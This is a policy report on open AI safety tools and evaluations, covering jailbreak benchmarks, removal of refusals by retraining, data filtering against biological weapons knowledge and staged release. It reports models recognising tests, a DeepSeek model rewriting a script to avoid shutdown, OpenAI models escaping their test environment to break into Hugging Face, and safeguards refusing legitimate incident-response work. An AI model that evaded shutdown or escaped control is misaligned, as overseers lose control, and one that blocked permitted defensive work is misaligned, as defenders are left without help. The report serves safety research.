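The licence makes gpt-oss-safeguard permanently available, but it does not oblige anyone to update it. Bertucio de Hollembeak writes in *Releasing and consuming open source* that a free tool becomes a reliable solution only with maintenance, user feedback and an active community. ROOST appoints maintainers for Osprey and Coop, and can replace them if they stop working. If ROOST neglected a program, anyone could copy the code and continue developing it. ROOST could still miss its timelines, because it bases them on assumptions about the size of its team and the engineering help it receives.

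A classifier is harder to maintain than a program. Any competent engineer can repair Coop, but updating a classifier to catch new jailbreaks requires recent examples, and frontier developers hold most of those. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard as a "research preview" and promised further work with the community, but set no schedule. A developer still using the October 2025 version would have a classifier whose training predates a year of new attacks. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for jailbreak reports could retrain open classifiers on the attacks it receives, though attackers could also practise on the improved versions.

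A small company with nobody to install and test new versions can pay a vendor to run the software. Musubi, for example, sells a hosted version of Coop. Because Coop's core is open, a customer unhappy with the service can move to another vendor or run the software in-house.

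## Open evaluation tools and shared test results

A developer that puts a free classifier in front of its model still has to check whether the two together stop misuse. It can do this with Inspect, a free framework for building and running evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, released Inspect in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Inspect's licence lets anyone use and change it.

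### How an Inspect test works

In the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, an evaluation is a "task" made up of a dataset, a solver and a scorer. To test whether its model gives advice on extreme dieting, the start-up with the homework helper could build a dataset with 200 requests in one column and marking guidance in the other, such as "does not name a minimum calorie intake".

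The solver produces an answer to each request. The simplest solver sends the request to the model and collects the reply, while a more elaborate one runs the model as an agent that uses tools over many steps inside an isolated computer environment. The scorer then marks the answers. It can compare text when only one answer is right, but it uses a model to judge free-form replies against the guidance. By default the model under test can be the one marking its own answers, so the start-up should choose a different model as the judge. A simple task takes about 20 lines of code.

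Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made tests. It works with models from over 20 providers and with models stored on a team's own computers. One engineer could install it on Monday and try a few ready-made tests on 50 questions each. Colleagues who know the product could spend the next two days writing 200 requests of their own. The team could run these requests and read the answers on Thursday, then correct the guidance and repeat the test on Friday.

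The computing is cheap. Suppose each request and each reply is 500 tokens long, and the grader reads 1,200 tokens and writes 200. At $1 per million tokens read and $4 per million written, 200 requests cost about 90 cents and 3,000 cost about $14. Staff time costs more because somebody has to check the grader's marks, and reading all 3,000 answers at a minute each would take 50 hours.

Tests of agents can be much more expensive. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 could use up to 100 million tokens on each of ten attempts to break into a simulated company network. (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) At $1 per million tokens, the ten attempts would cost up to $1,000, and experts had to build the network first. Inspect lets a team cap the tokens, time and money a test uses, but a low cap may hide what the model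 could do with more.

### What 200 clean answers prove

If the homework helper passes all 200 requests, its true failure rate could still be well above zero. A model that fails with probability *p* passes 200 independent requests with probability (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%, so passing all 200 makes a higher failure rate unlikely. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After *n* trials without a failure, the true rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

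The last column applies each bound to the service from the previous section, which received 100 harmful requests a day.

| Requests without a failure | True failure rate is probably below | Harmful answers per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9.5 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1 |

These bounds assume that the requests are independent and resemble what users will send. If the team wrote 20 requests and reworded each one ten times, it may have learned little more than it would from 20 independent trials, for which the bound is about 14%. Attackers also look for requests that the team didn't think of.

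A small test is much better at showing that a safeguard is weak than at showing that it is strong. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused none of ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software, so it would probably comply with at least 74% of similar tasks (at 95% confidence). But CAISI's separate set of openly malicious hacking requests had only 30 items, so even a perfect score would have been consistent with a failure rate as high as 9.5% at the same confidence level.

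### Petri and the MLCommons benchmarks

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests behaviour that fixed questions rarely reveal, such as deception and flattery. Suppose a company wants to know whether its model for hospital paperwork would hide a mistake from a doctor. The company describes the situation, and an "auditor" model plays the doctor in a conversation of many turns. A "judge" model then scores the transcript. Anthropic estimated that testing one such idea takes minutes of hands-on effort. The company still has to pay for the auditor and judge models, and should read some transcripts to check the judge's scores.

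Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against this, along with 70 new scenarios. Version 3.0, released in May 2026, has an add-on called Dish, which tests a model with the instructions and surrounding software it has in real use. Anthropic has handed Petri over to Meridian Labs so that other companies will regard its results as neutral.

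MLCommons, an industry consortium, offers AILuminate, a standard test that covers 12 kinds of harm. For each language, it has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test. A group of classifiers marks the answers, and most grades compare the model's violation rate with that of a reference system. "Good", for instance, means between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as the reference. The top grade, "Excellent", requires a violation rate below 0.1%, and no model has reached it. The official test has enough prompts to show an overall rate that low. But if the prompts divide evenly among the 12 harms, each harm has only 1,000, and a run with no violations on one harm shows only that the rate for that harm is below 0.3%.

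MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark repeats the safety test under attack and measures how much the score falls. All 39 models that MLCommons tested scored lower under attack. The benchmark is still a draft. MLCommons says that it covers only English and that its scoring is not accurate enough for high-stakes decisions. A full version was due in early 2026, but in February MLCommons instead published a method for classifying attacks.

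| Tool | What it measures | Latest version | How a small developer uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Whatever the task's author chooses | 0.3.233 | Runs it alone |
| Petri | Behaviour in simulated conversations | 3.0 | Runs it alone |
| AILuminate Safety | Harmful answers to single prompts | 1.0 | Practises alone, then asks MLCommons for an official test |
| AILuminate Jailbreak | Loss of safety under attack | 0.5 (draft) | Can learn from the published method, but not from the secret attacks |

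### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

Developers can also share test results. In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and published the findings that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help with simulated misuse. Most models from both companies sometimes flattered users to a worrying degree. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed their developers' instructions well when users tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often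 and made more mistakes.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists such cross-testing among the ways leading companies can cooperate, because it exposes blind spots specific to one company. The findings about jailbreaks and misuse support this. A small developer has no comparable tests to offer in exchange, so it is unlikely to be included in an exercise like this one. Small developers did benefit later, since Anthropic had used automated auditors in the exercise and released Petri soon afterwards. Two start-ups could also swap their own Inspect tests, which would at least give each one questions its engineers had not seen.

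### Public tests of open-weight models

Government bodies test some open-weight models without any such exchange. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the model's release in June 2026. Z.ai had published no test results on hacking ability, safeguards or agent hijacking, so CAISI's results were new to anyone building on the model. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, as many of those builders would.

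CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, but it resisted all 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried. A company choosing a model to handle its email could use that second result directly, although GLM-5.2 was more vulnerable than the closed American models to attacks tailored to it.

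The results of the joint British and American test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, when a warning could still affect the release. Kimi K3 broke all the way through a simulated network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop the attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, a team that could run only five attempts would have had a 59% chance of seeing no successes.

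CAISI has interests of its own. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that CAISI's 2025 evaluation found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaks than American ones. It also reports that the evaluation served a government plan that also aims to secure American leadership in AI. CAISI measures the censorship and popularity of Chinese models as well as their safety. The results are still useful, particularly where CAISI used public tests that others can repeat.

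Chinese organisations test both countries' models. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed 18 models for dangers such as hacking, manipulation and self-replication. The laboratory sorted them into green, yellow and red zones, where red means development or use should stop, and put none in red. It ran part of this work on Inspect, so Chinese, British and American testers already share some tools.

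Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the Shanghai assessment with 13 newer models, seven of them open-weight, and tested remedies. They found that flaws in as little as 1% to 5% of the training data were enough to make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. A start-up adapting a model can act on this by checking its data before training. They also found that safety reminders in an agent's instructions gave only superficial protection as the agent built up its own memory and tools.

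### Secret questions and flattering scores

Public tests help developers most when they include the questions, because developers can then see exactly where their models fail. But some questions, like working jailbreaks, are too hazardous to publish. MLCommons doesn't publish its attack prompts, CAISI keeps its hacking and biology questions private, and the Frontier Model Forum restricts some of its datasets.

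Publishing harmless test questions creates a different problem, because they can end up in training data and a model may then remember the answers. On a public software engineering test, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, close to GPT-5.5's 81%. On a private test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The two tests contain different tasks, so leaked answers may not fully explain the wider gap, but anyone relying on the public scores would have thought the models nearly equal.

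A developer can also mislead customers with accurate scores. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the tasks that asked an agent to develop an attack without stating a malicious purpose. A company that published only the first result would make its model look well guarded. Customers would need to know what each test covers. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, a method released in September 2026, can help by analysing benchmarks question by question to find which abilities they measure.

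MLCommons' division of its prompts into public and private halves is a reasonable compromise. Developers can practise on the public half and learn from individual mistakes, and a much worse result on the private half would suggest that they had tuned their model to the public prompts. However, someone other than the developer has to run the private half.

### Where the expert testers work

Many of the people best able to run such tests now work closely with the largest companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had access similar to that of Anthropic employees. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements covering Apollo Research, Goodfire, Transluce and METR.

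Evaluators have good reason to focus on frontier developers. The strongest models have abilities that no others have, and their developers use them internally before release, when outsiders can examine them only with the developer's cooperation. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model. But this focus puts smaller developers at a considerable disadvantage. Six evaluators working separately for 46 weeks a year could each spend two weeks with 23 developers, reaching 138 in total. Most of those developers' models would be much less dangerous than frontier models, so a sponsor should start with the open-weight builders closest to the frontier.

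The nearest equivalent for an open-weight builder is the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise. The two agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI tested the model through its public interface and placed no one inside DeepSeek. It found that jailbreaks lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and that external guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points.

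DeepSeek can afford such a study, but a ten-person company probably can't. A public body or a group of frontier developers could pay for one, or several start-ups that build on the same model could share the cost. For less money, an assessor could spend a day reviewing a start-up's own Inspect tests, which would catch badly written questions and unreliable marking.

### When the model changes

Several start-ups can share one assessment only if the result holds for each start-up's version of the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new data is harmless. A company that teaches GLM-5.2 to fill in hospital forms therefore can't assume that CAISI's findings apply to its product. It should run the same tests before and after training and compare the results. With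 Inspect, the second run takes little extra work.

Removing external guardrails also changes the results. In Concordia AI's tests, the DeepSeek model rewrote a script to avoid being shut down in 12% of relevant cases with guardrails and 40% without them. The exact rates are uncertain because the model often recognised this kind of test, but the gap shows why a result from a hosted service may not apply to the downloadable version.

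DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December 2026 that addresses this. As ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports, the company will retest each model without external guardrails before releasing its weights, and will approve open release separately from online use. In each of four areas of risk, it will compare the model with the strongest open and closed models available:

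| Level | The model's dangerous abilities | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open model's | Standard procedure |
| L2 | Equal to the best open model's or stronger, but below the leading closed models' | Measures to reduce the risk, tests without guardrails and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to the leading closed models' or stronger | Also a documented safety margin below critical thresholds |

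A model's level, like a jailbreak's severity rating, can fall when another builder releases a stronger open model. An L2 model could then become L1 and face lighter checks without being any safer. If several builders adopt the same rule, each release relaxes the conditions for the next.

A model still has the refusals it learned in training after its external guardrails are removed. CAISI did not test versions of GLM-5.2 without those refusals, and it described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. To find out what a determined user could get from the weights, a builder has to train the refusals out of its own copy and test the result.

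## Removing dangerous knowledge before an open-weight release

Suppose an open-weight builder trains the refusals out of a test copy of its new model and finds that the copy could help someone make a biological weapon. Classifiers and account monitoring can't prevent misuse of downloaded copies, so the builder has to change what the weights contain. The most promising way is to remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it.

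### Why safeguards fail once weights are public

Besides leaving out the filters, users can retrain a downloaded model until it stops refusing. People have already retrained thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Developers usually teach refusals late in training, after the model has learned the dangerous knowledge, so retraining only has to remove the refusals. Some developers go further and try to make a finished model forget a subject. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found that even the best of these methods withstood only several hundred steps of retraining (slight adjustments to the weights, each made after a batch of examples) when independent teams attacked them.

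A builder can't withdraw an open-weight model after finding a mistake in it. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It has no way to withdraw gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

### The Deep Ignorance filter

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether a model that never learned a subject would be harder to misuse. Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, and the UK AI Security Institute trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied what they removed from the training data. They used related but fairly harmless biology, such as laboratory techniques in virology, as a stand-in for weapons knowledge.

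The filter worked in two stages. A language model produced a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology, and software searched every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two matches stayed in the training data. The rest went to a small classifier, which used the whole text to predict whether the document was about the unwanted subject. A history of the 1918 influenza pandemic might contain several listed terms and still pass.

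The two stages together remove less harmless text than the word list alone. In the last phase of training, when the model gets higher-quality text, the list flagged 9.36% of documents, and the classifier let about 47% of those back in. The researchers also tried a stricter filter that skipped the classifier and removed everything the list flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training.

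Filtering took little computation. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computation that went into training a model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, which would cost roughly $11,500 at $4 per processor-hour.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Measuring what they no longer knew was harder, because always picking the longest answer on the standard multiple-choice test scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

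### How much retraining the protection withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subjects. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best protections added after training. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles restored none of the knowledge. This matters to honest companies that adapt a model, because the same harmless retraining quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that disrupts how a finished model handles a subject.

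Ten thousand training steps is still not many. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker who already had suitable text could undo the effect of filtering for less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is no obstacle, but expect the text to be difficult to obtain. The public dataset and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a truly dangerous collection would need rarer expertise. If they are right, filtering is most effective against people who lack that expertise, who are also the people a knowledgeable model would help most.

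The reason for the resistance is disputed. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the released models in much shorter runs. They found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear even though neither model's knowledge had changed, so missing knowledge may not fully explain the resistance.

The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use dangerous information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the abstract came with the question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text.

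Removing dangerous knowledge from a model leaves a serious gap, because many models now run as agents that can search the web for it. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper with a search tool could also read it without the model. That is only partly reassuring, since a novice may need the model to explain the paper. But a model that lacks this knowledge may also fail to find the right paper, just as human novices search less well than experts. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

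### Later studies and larger models

Later work has made filters more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was only about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better as models grew. The filtered model also learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered one, so a builder can still add refusal training after filtering.

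In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and, at intervals during training, also pushed the model away from the removed text. A model with a billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical retraining to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is a twentyfold gain, but 2.09 million tokens is still only about a hundredth of one percent of the text used to train the model. The method also reduced the model's knowledge of biology.

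Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested models that predict the properties of proteins. Developers usually release such models with open weights, and people could misuse them to design pathogens. The researchers removed virus proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. This weakened the models' predictions about viruses, especially in larger models, and left other predictions largely intact. But retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. Most of the relevant protein data is public, so an attacker would not face the kind of data shortage that O'Brien and colleagues rely on. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the data or to the models themselves may be necessary.

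There is little evidence from larger language models. Maiwald and colleagues cite a July 2026 study by Roland and others that found filtering became more effective as models grew, up to 5 billion parameters. OpenAI applied filters from GPT-4o to the data for gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters. This roughly halved several biology datasets but had no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. The filtering was much milder than in Deep Ignorance, since a model trained on half the papers on a subject can still learn it. Casper and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that results depend on details, which developers often leave out of their published documents.

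Some developers do not yet filter training text for weapons knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A builder also needs to know how dangerous its model could become if attackers modified it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out by training copies of the model as an attacker might. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed the attacker was a skilled team that could not train such a model from scratch but could collect specialist data and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. They trained one copy to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without harming its other abilities. They then used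 OpenAI's own best methods to train copies to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking.

They compared these copies with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level, at which a model would meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

| | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
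|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | Generally the best, often by a small margin |
| Biology, tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access |
| Hacking | Worse on every test that any model could do | Not compared |

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's score. OpenAI judged that the release would add a little biological capability to what was already public, and published the weights.

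The comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models in the same way. But the test could also have missed abilities, because the team did not try to teach the model the documents that the filters had removed, and acknowledged that its training data was small and incomplete. A hostile team can also return to the same weights years later with better methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* describes worst-case testing as a shared international priority, although how to estimate the worst case rigorously remains unclear.

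Few small builders could repeat OpenAI's test. Matching the adversary OpenAI imagined would take at least $1 million worth of computing. OpenAI also recruited 12 biologists with doctorates to provide a human baseline for only one of its evaluations. A small builder would then have to guard a deliberately dangerous copy of its model against theft.

A small retraining test is affordable. The four retraining runs in the Deep Ignorance study took about 17 hours on two processors, or some $170 at $5 per processor-hour. A test of that size can expose a weak safeguard in a small model, but it can't show how much a well-funded team could achieve. It may be enough for models well below the frontier, for which Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks. Sponsors should reserve their funding for the most capable open-weight models. Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model except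 gpt-oss whose developer had reported such a test before release.

### Who can use a filter, and who inherits it

Filtering training data helps only developers who train a model from scratch. A start-up that adapts Qwen or GLM for hospital paperwork inherits whatever the original model learned, and cannot remove it by filtering its own small dataset.

| Recipient | What others can usefully pass on | What it still cannot do |
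|---|---|---|
| Builder that trains from scratch | Filter code, word lists, classifiers, ready-filtered data | Filter a model it has already trained |
| Builder that adapts a published model | A record of what the original builder removed, and worst-case test results | Add the protection afterwards |
| Company that hosts an adapted model | The same record, and a classifier to run in front of the model | Protect copies that others have downloaded |

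One upstream builder's decision can therefore protect many others. If it spends $11,500 on filtering and 500 groups adapt its model, the filtering costs $23 per adapted model, and none of the 500 groups has to do anything. Tse and colleagues warn that flaws spread in the same way.

Further training can also restore knowledge that the builder filtered out. Retraining on encyclopedia articles did not, but a company that trains a filtered model on virology papers for a legitimate laboratory would presumably restore part of it. The builder should state which subjects it filtered, so that such a company knows to test its model again.

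O'Brien and colleagues published their code, models and filtered training data. *Bergson (2026)* presents a free tool for tracing what a model learned to specific training text. The paper used one of the filtered models to find the individual words that teach sensitive biology. Removing those words raised the model's error on a biosecurity test about 21 times as much as removing words at random. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai can also use public tools like these. The Frontier Model Forum's private channel excludes all three companies, and many small developers adapt their models.

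### What filtering gives away and what it costs

A published filter shows roughly what its makers consider dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the text they had removed, as a precaution. Their word list reveals little because it flags millions of documents, most of them harmless. A more precise filter keeps more useful text, but it is riskier to publish because it identifies the dangerous passages more accurately. Builders could share broad filters openly and have a trusted body run the precise ones on their data.

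Filtering may also deprive doctors and vaccine researchers of useful knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that removing medical text slightly reduced a model's performance in biology, and an actual weapons filter would most affect the subjects closest to what it removes. A vaccine researcher can make up for the loss by giving the model the papers it needs, although the same workaround is the main weakness of filtering. Another possible solution, based on the study by Roland and others, is to train the model so that the dangerous knowledge sits in a separate part of its weights, publish it without that part, and offer the complete version only to trusted users.

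The objection about hacking is harder to answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Defenders need most attack skills too, and these skills grow out of ordinary programming. OpenAI's test supports this, since extra training on hacking challenges barely improved gpt-oss, and most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. A builder could hardly remove the ability to hack without also removing the ability to work through a long programming task, which most customers want.

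Filtering therefore protects well against the rare and terrible danger of biological misuse, but does little about the cyberattacks that officials were reporting in autumn 2026. Even for biology, filtering is less valuable if an equally capable unfiltered model is free to download.

### Releasing a model in stages

A builder that cannot remove a dangerous ability from a model can delay publishing the weights. In a staged release, it first lets a few vetted testers use the model, then offers access through its own servers, and publishes the weights last. Until that last step, it can still watch for misuse, correct the model or stop the release.

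Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages because of its dual-use risks, according to the framework it wrote with Concordia AI. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This is the developer's own account, but it shows that a leading open-weight company can accept a delay.

Tse and colleagues tie the method of release to the level of risk. A builder may publish the weights at once if even maliciously altered copies would pose an acceptable risk. For models of intermediate risk, they recommend a staged release, downloads that require approval, or access through a server. If a model crosses a red line, the builder should suspend the release. A builder that discovers this only after publishing the weights can only help others defend themselves.

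Releasing a model in stages requires servers to run it and staff to watch the traffic, which a small builder may not be able to afford. A sponsor could pay a hosting company to do this for a few weeks. Technical ways of sharing only part of a model are less practical so far. A builder can keep some of the model's layers on its own server, but this slows every answer, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Casper and colleagues report that methods for running a model in encrypted form can handle only tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than any model discussed here has.

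The delay protects people only if somebody uses it, for example to patch software that the model can break into. Its value also depends on what competitors do. Özcan and colleagues would make openness depend on demonstrated safety, but they observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. If a rival has already published an equally capable model, the builder loses users by waiting and defenders gain no extra time. Staged release is most useful for a model that is ahead of every other open one, and the builder of such a model is likely to be a large company that can afford the stages.

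## The Hugging Face intrusion and access to frontier models for defenders

Delaying an open-weight release gives defenders time, but they also need a capable model that does not refuse defensive work. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open-weight AI. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with hosted American frontier models, but safeguards blocked much of the work, so they used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

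### What the two companies reported

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes the response. The company's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. Staff removed the attacker, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. They also needed to determine the effect of each of the more than 17,000 events in their log.

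Analysing such a log means giving a model the attacker's real commands and code. The team first sent this material to frontier models through commercial interfaces, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish a responder from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face did not name the models at first. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

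The team then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Agents built on the model reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. According to Hugging Face, this took hours instead of days, and neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left the company's systems. The attacker had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that the public models had been tampered with. Such tampering could have harmed everyone who downloaded them.

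Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it published this account. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and run them without its usual classifiers to measure their maximum capabilities. It confirmed that Hugging Face had stopped the activity and begun its analysis before the two companies' teams made contact.

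OpenAI also wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes a talk OpenAI gave in August that complicates this account. After its internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and only then realised that its models were behind the attack.

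OpenAI also announced in its 21 July statement that it had admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted defenders, but by then the urgent work was over.

### Why safeguards stop defenders

A responder might ask a model what a piece of malicious code does and what it would reach next, and an intruder whose code has failed might ask the same thing. A classifier that sees only the request has little information to tell them apart, so a strict classifier blocks both. Out of caution, Anthropic accepts that Fable 5's safeguards block some tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous.

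These blocks also affect ordinary security work. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (April 2026), Helton describes asking Anthropic's coding tool to look for interesting patterns in new settings for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when programmers change shared code. The tool refused and gave a link to request an exemption.

GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face partly because it readily worked on attack code, a trait CAISI had recorded as a weakness. The model will do the same for an attacker who downloads it.

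### How vetted access works

OpenAI and Anthropic try to separate defenders from attackers by checking who is asking. OpenAI launched Trusted Access, with automated identity checks, in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. A small hosting company that applied today would describe its business and security work, and the person applying would show government identification. Approval is not automatic, according to OpenAI's guide for applicants, *Trusted Access for Cyber*. OpenAI also considers how far an applicant can strengthen security outside its own organisation, which favours large organisations and makers of widely used software.

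An approved company gets looser safeguards, though some refusals remain. In June, OpenAI offered approved defenders a version of GPT-5.5 that would analyse malware, review code for flaws and check patches. A second model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for people who test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission, and it required stronger checks. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported in August that OpenAI had reorganised the scheme into Blue and Red tiers.

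The company may use its access only on systems that it owns or has explicit permission to examine. It can't resell the access or build it into a product, and it needs a workspace separate from the one that serves its customers. OpenAI's normal data retention still applies. Under the programme's contract, which a start-up with ten employees might reasonably hesitate to sign, OpenAI may suspend access at its sole discretion and without a refund. If somebody misuses the company's credentials and a third party sues OpenAI, the company must pay, and the usual limits on its liability do not apply.

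Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, the July version was free, covered the Opus and Sonnet models, and required members to let Anthropic retain their data. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the October replacement, which has three tiers and includes the stronger Mythos 5.1. Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days and uses the retained data to look for misuse. Independent researchers and maintainers can join only the lowest tier. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organisation for the highest tier.

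### Who gets in and what they have fixed

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, has a narrower purpose than either verification programme. It gives selected organisations a Mythos model so that they can find and fix flaws in important software before attackers have similarly capable models. Its members are now moving into the top tier of the Cyber Verification Program.

| | Trusted Access for Cyber | Project Glasswing |
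|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Individuals and organisations that apply and pass OpenAI's checks | About 50 organisations at first, and about 150 more from June |
| Main test | Identity, planned use, risk and wider benefit | How much damage an attack on the organisation's software would do |
| Known members | Banks such as Citi, large technology firms, software security groups, researchers | Large technology firms, infrastructure companies, software nonprofits |
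| Small or open-source members | Number not given | Number not given |
| Fixes by members | Total not given | 217 recorded in open-source software; partners' repairs to their own products not counted |

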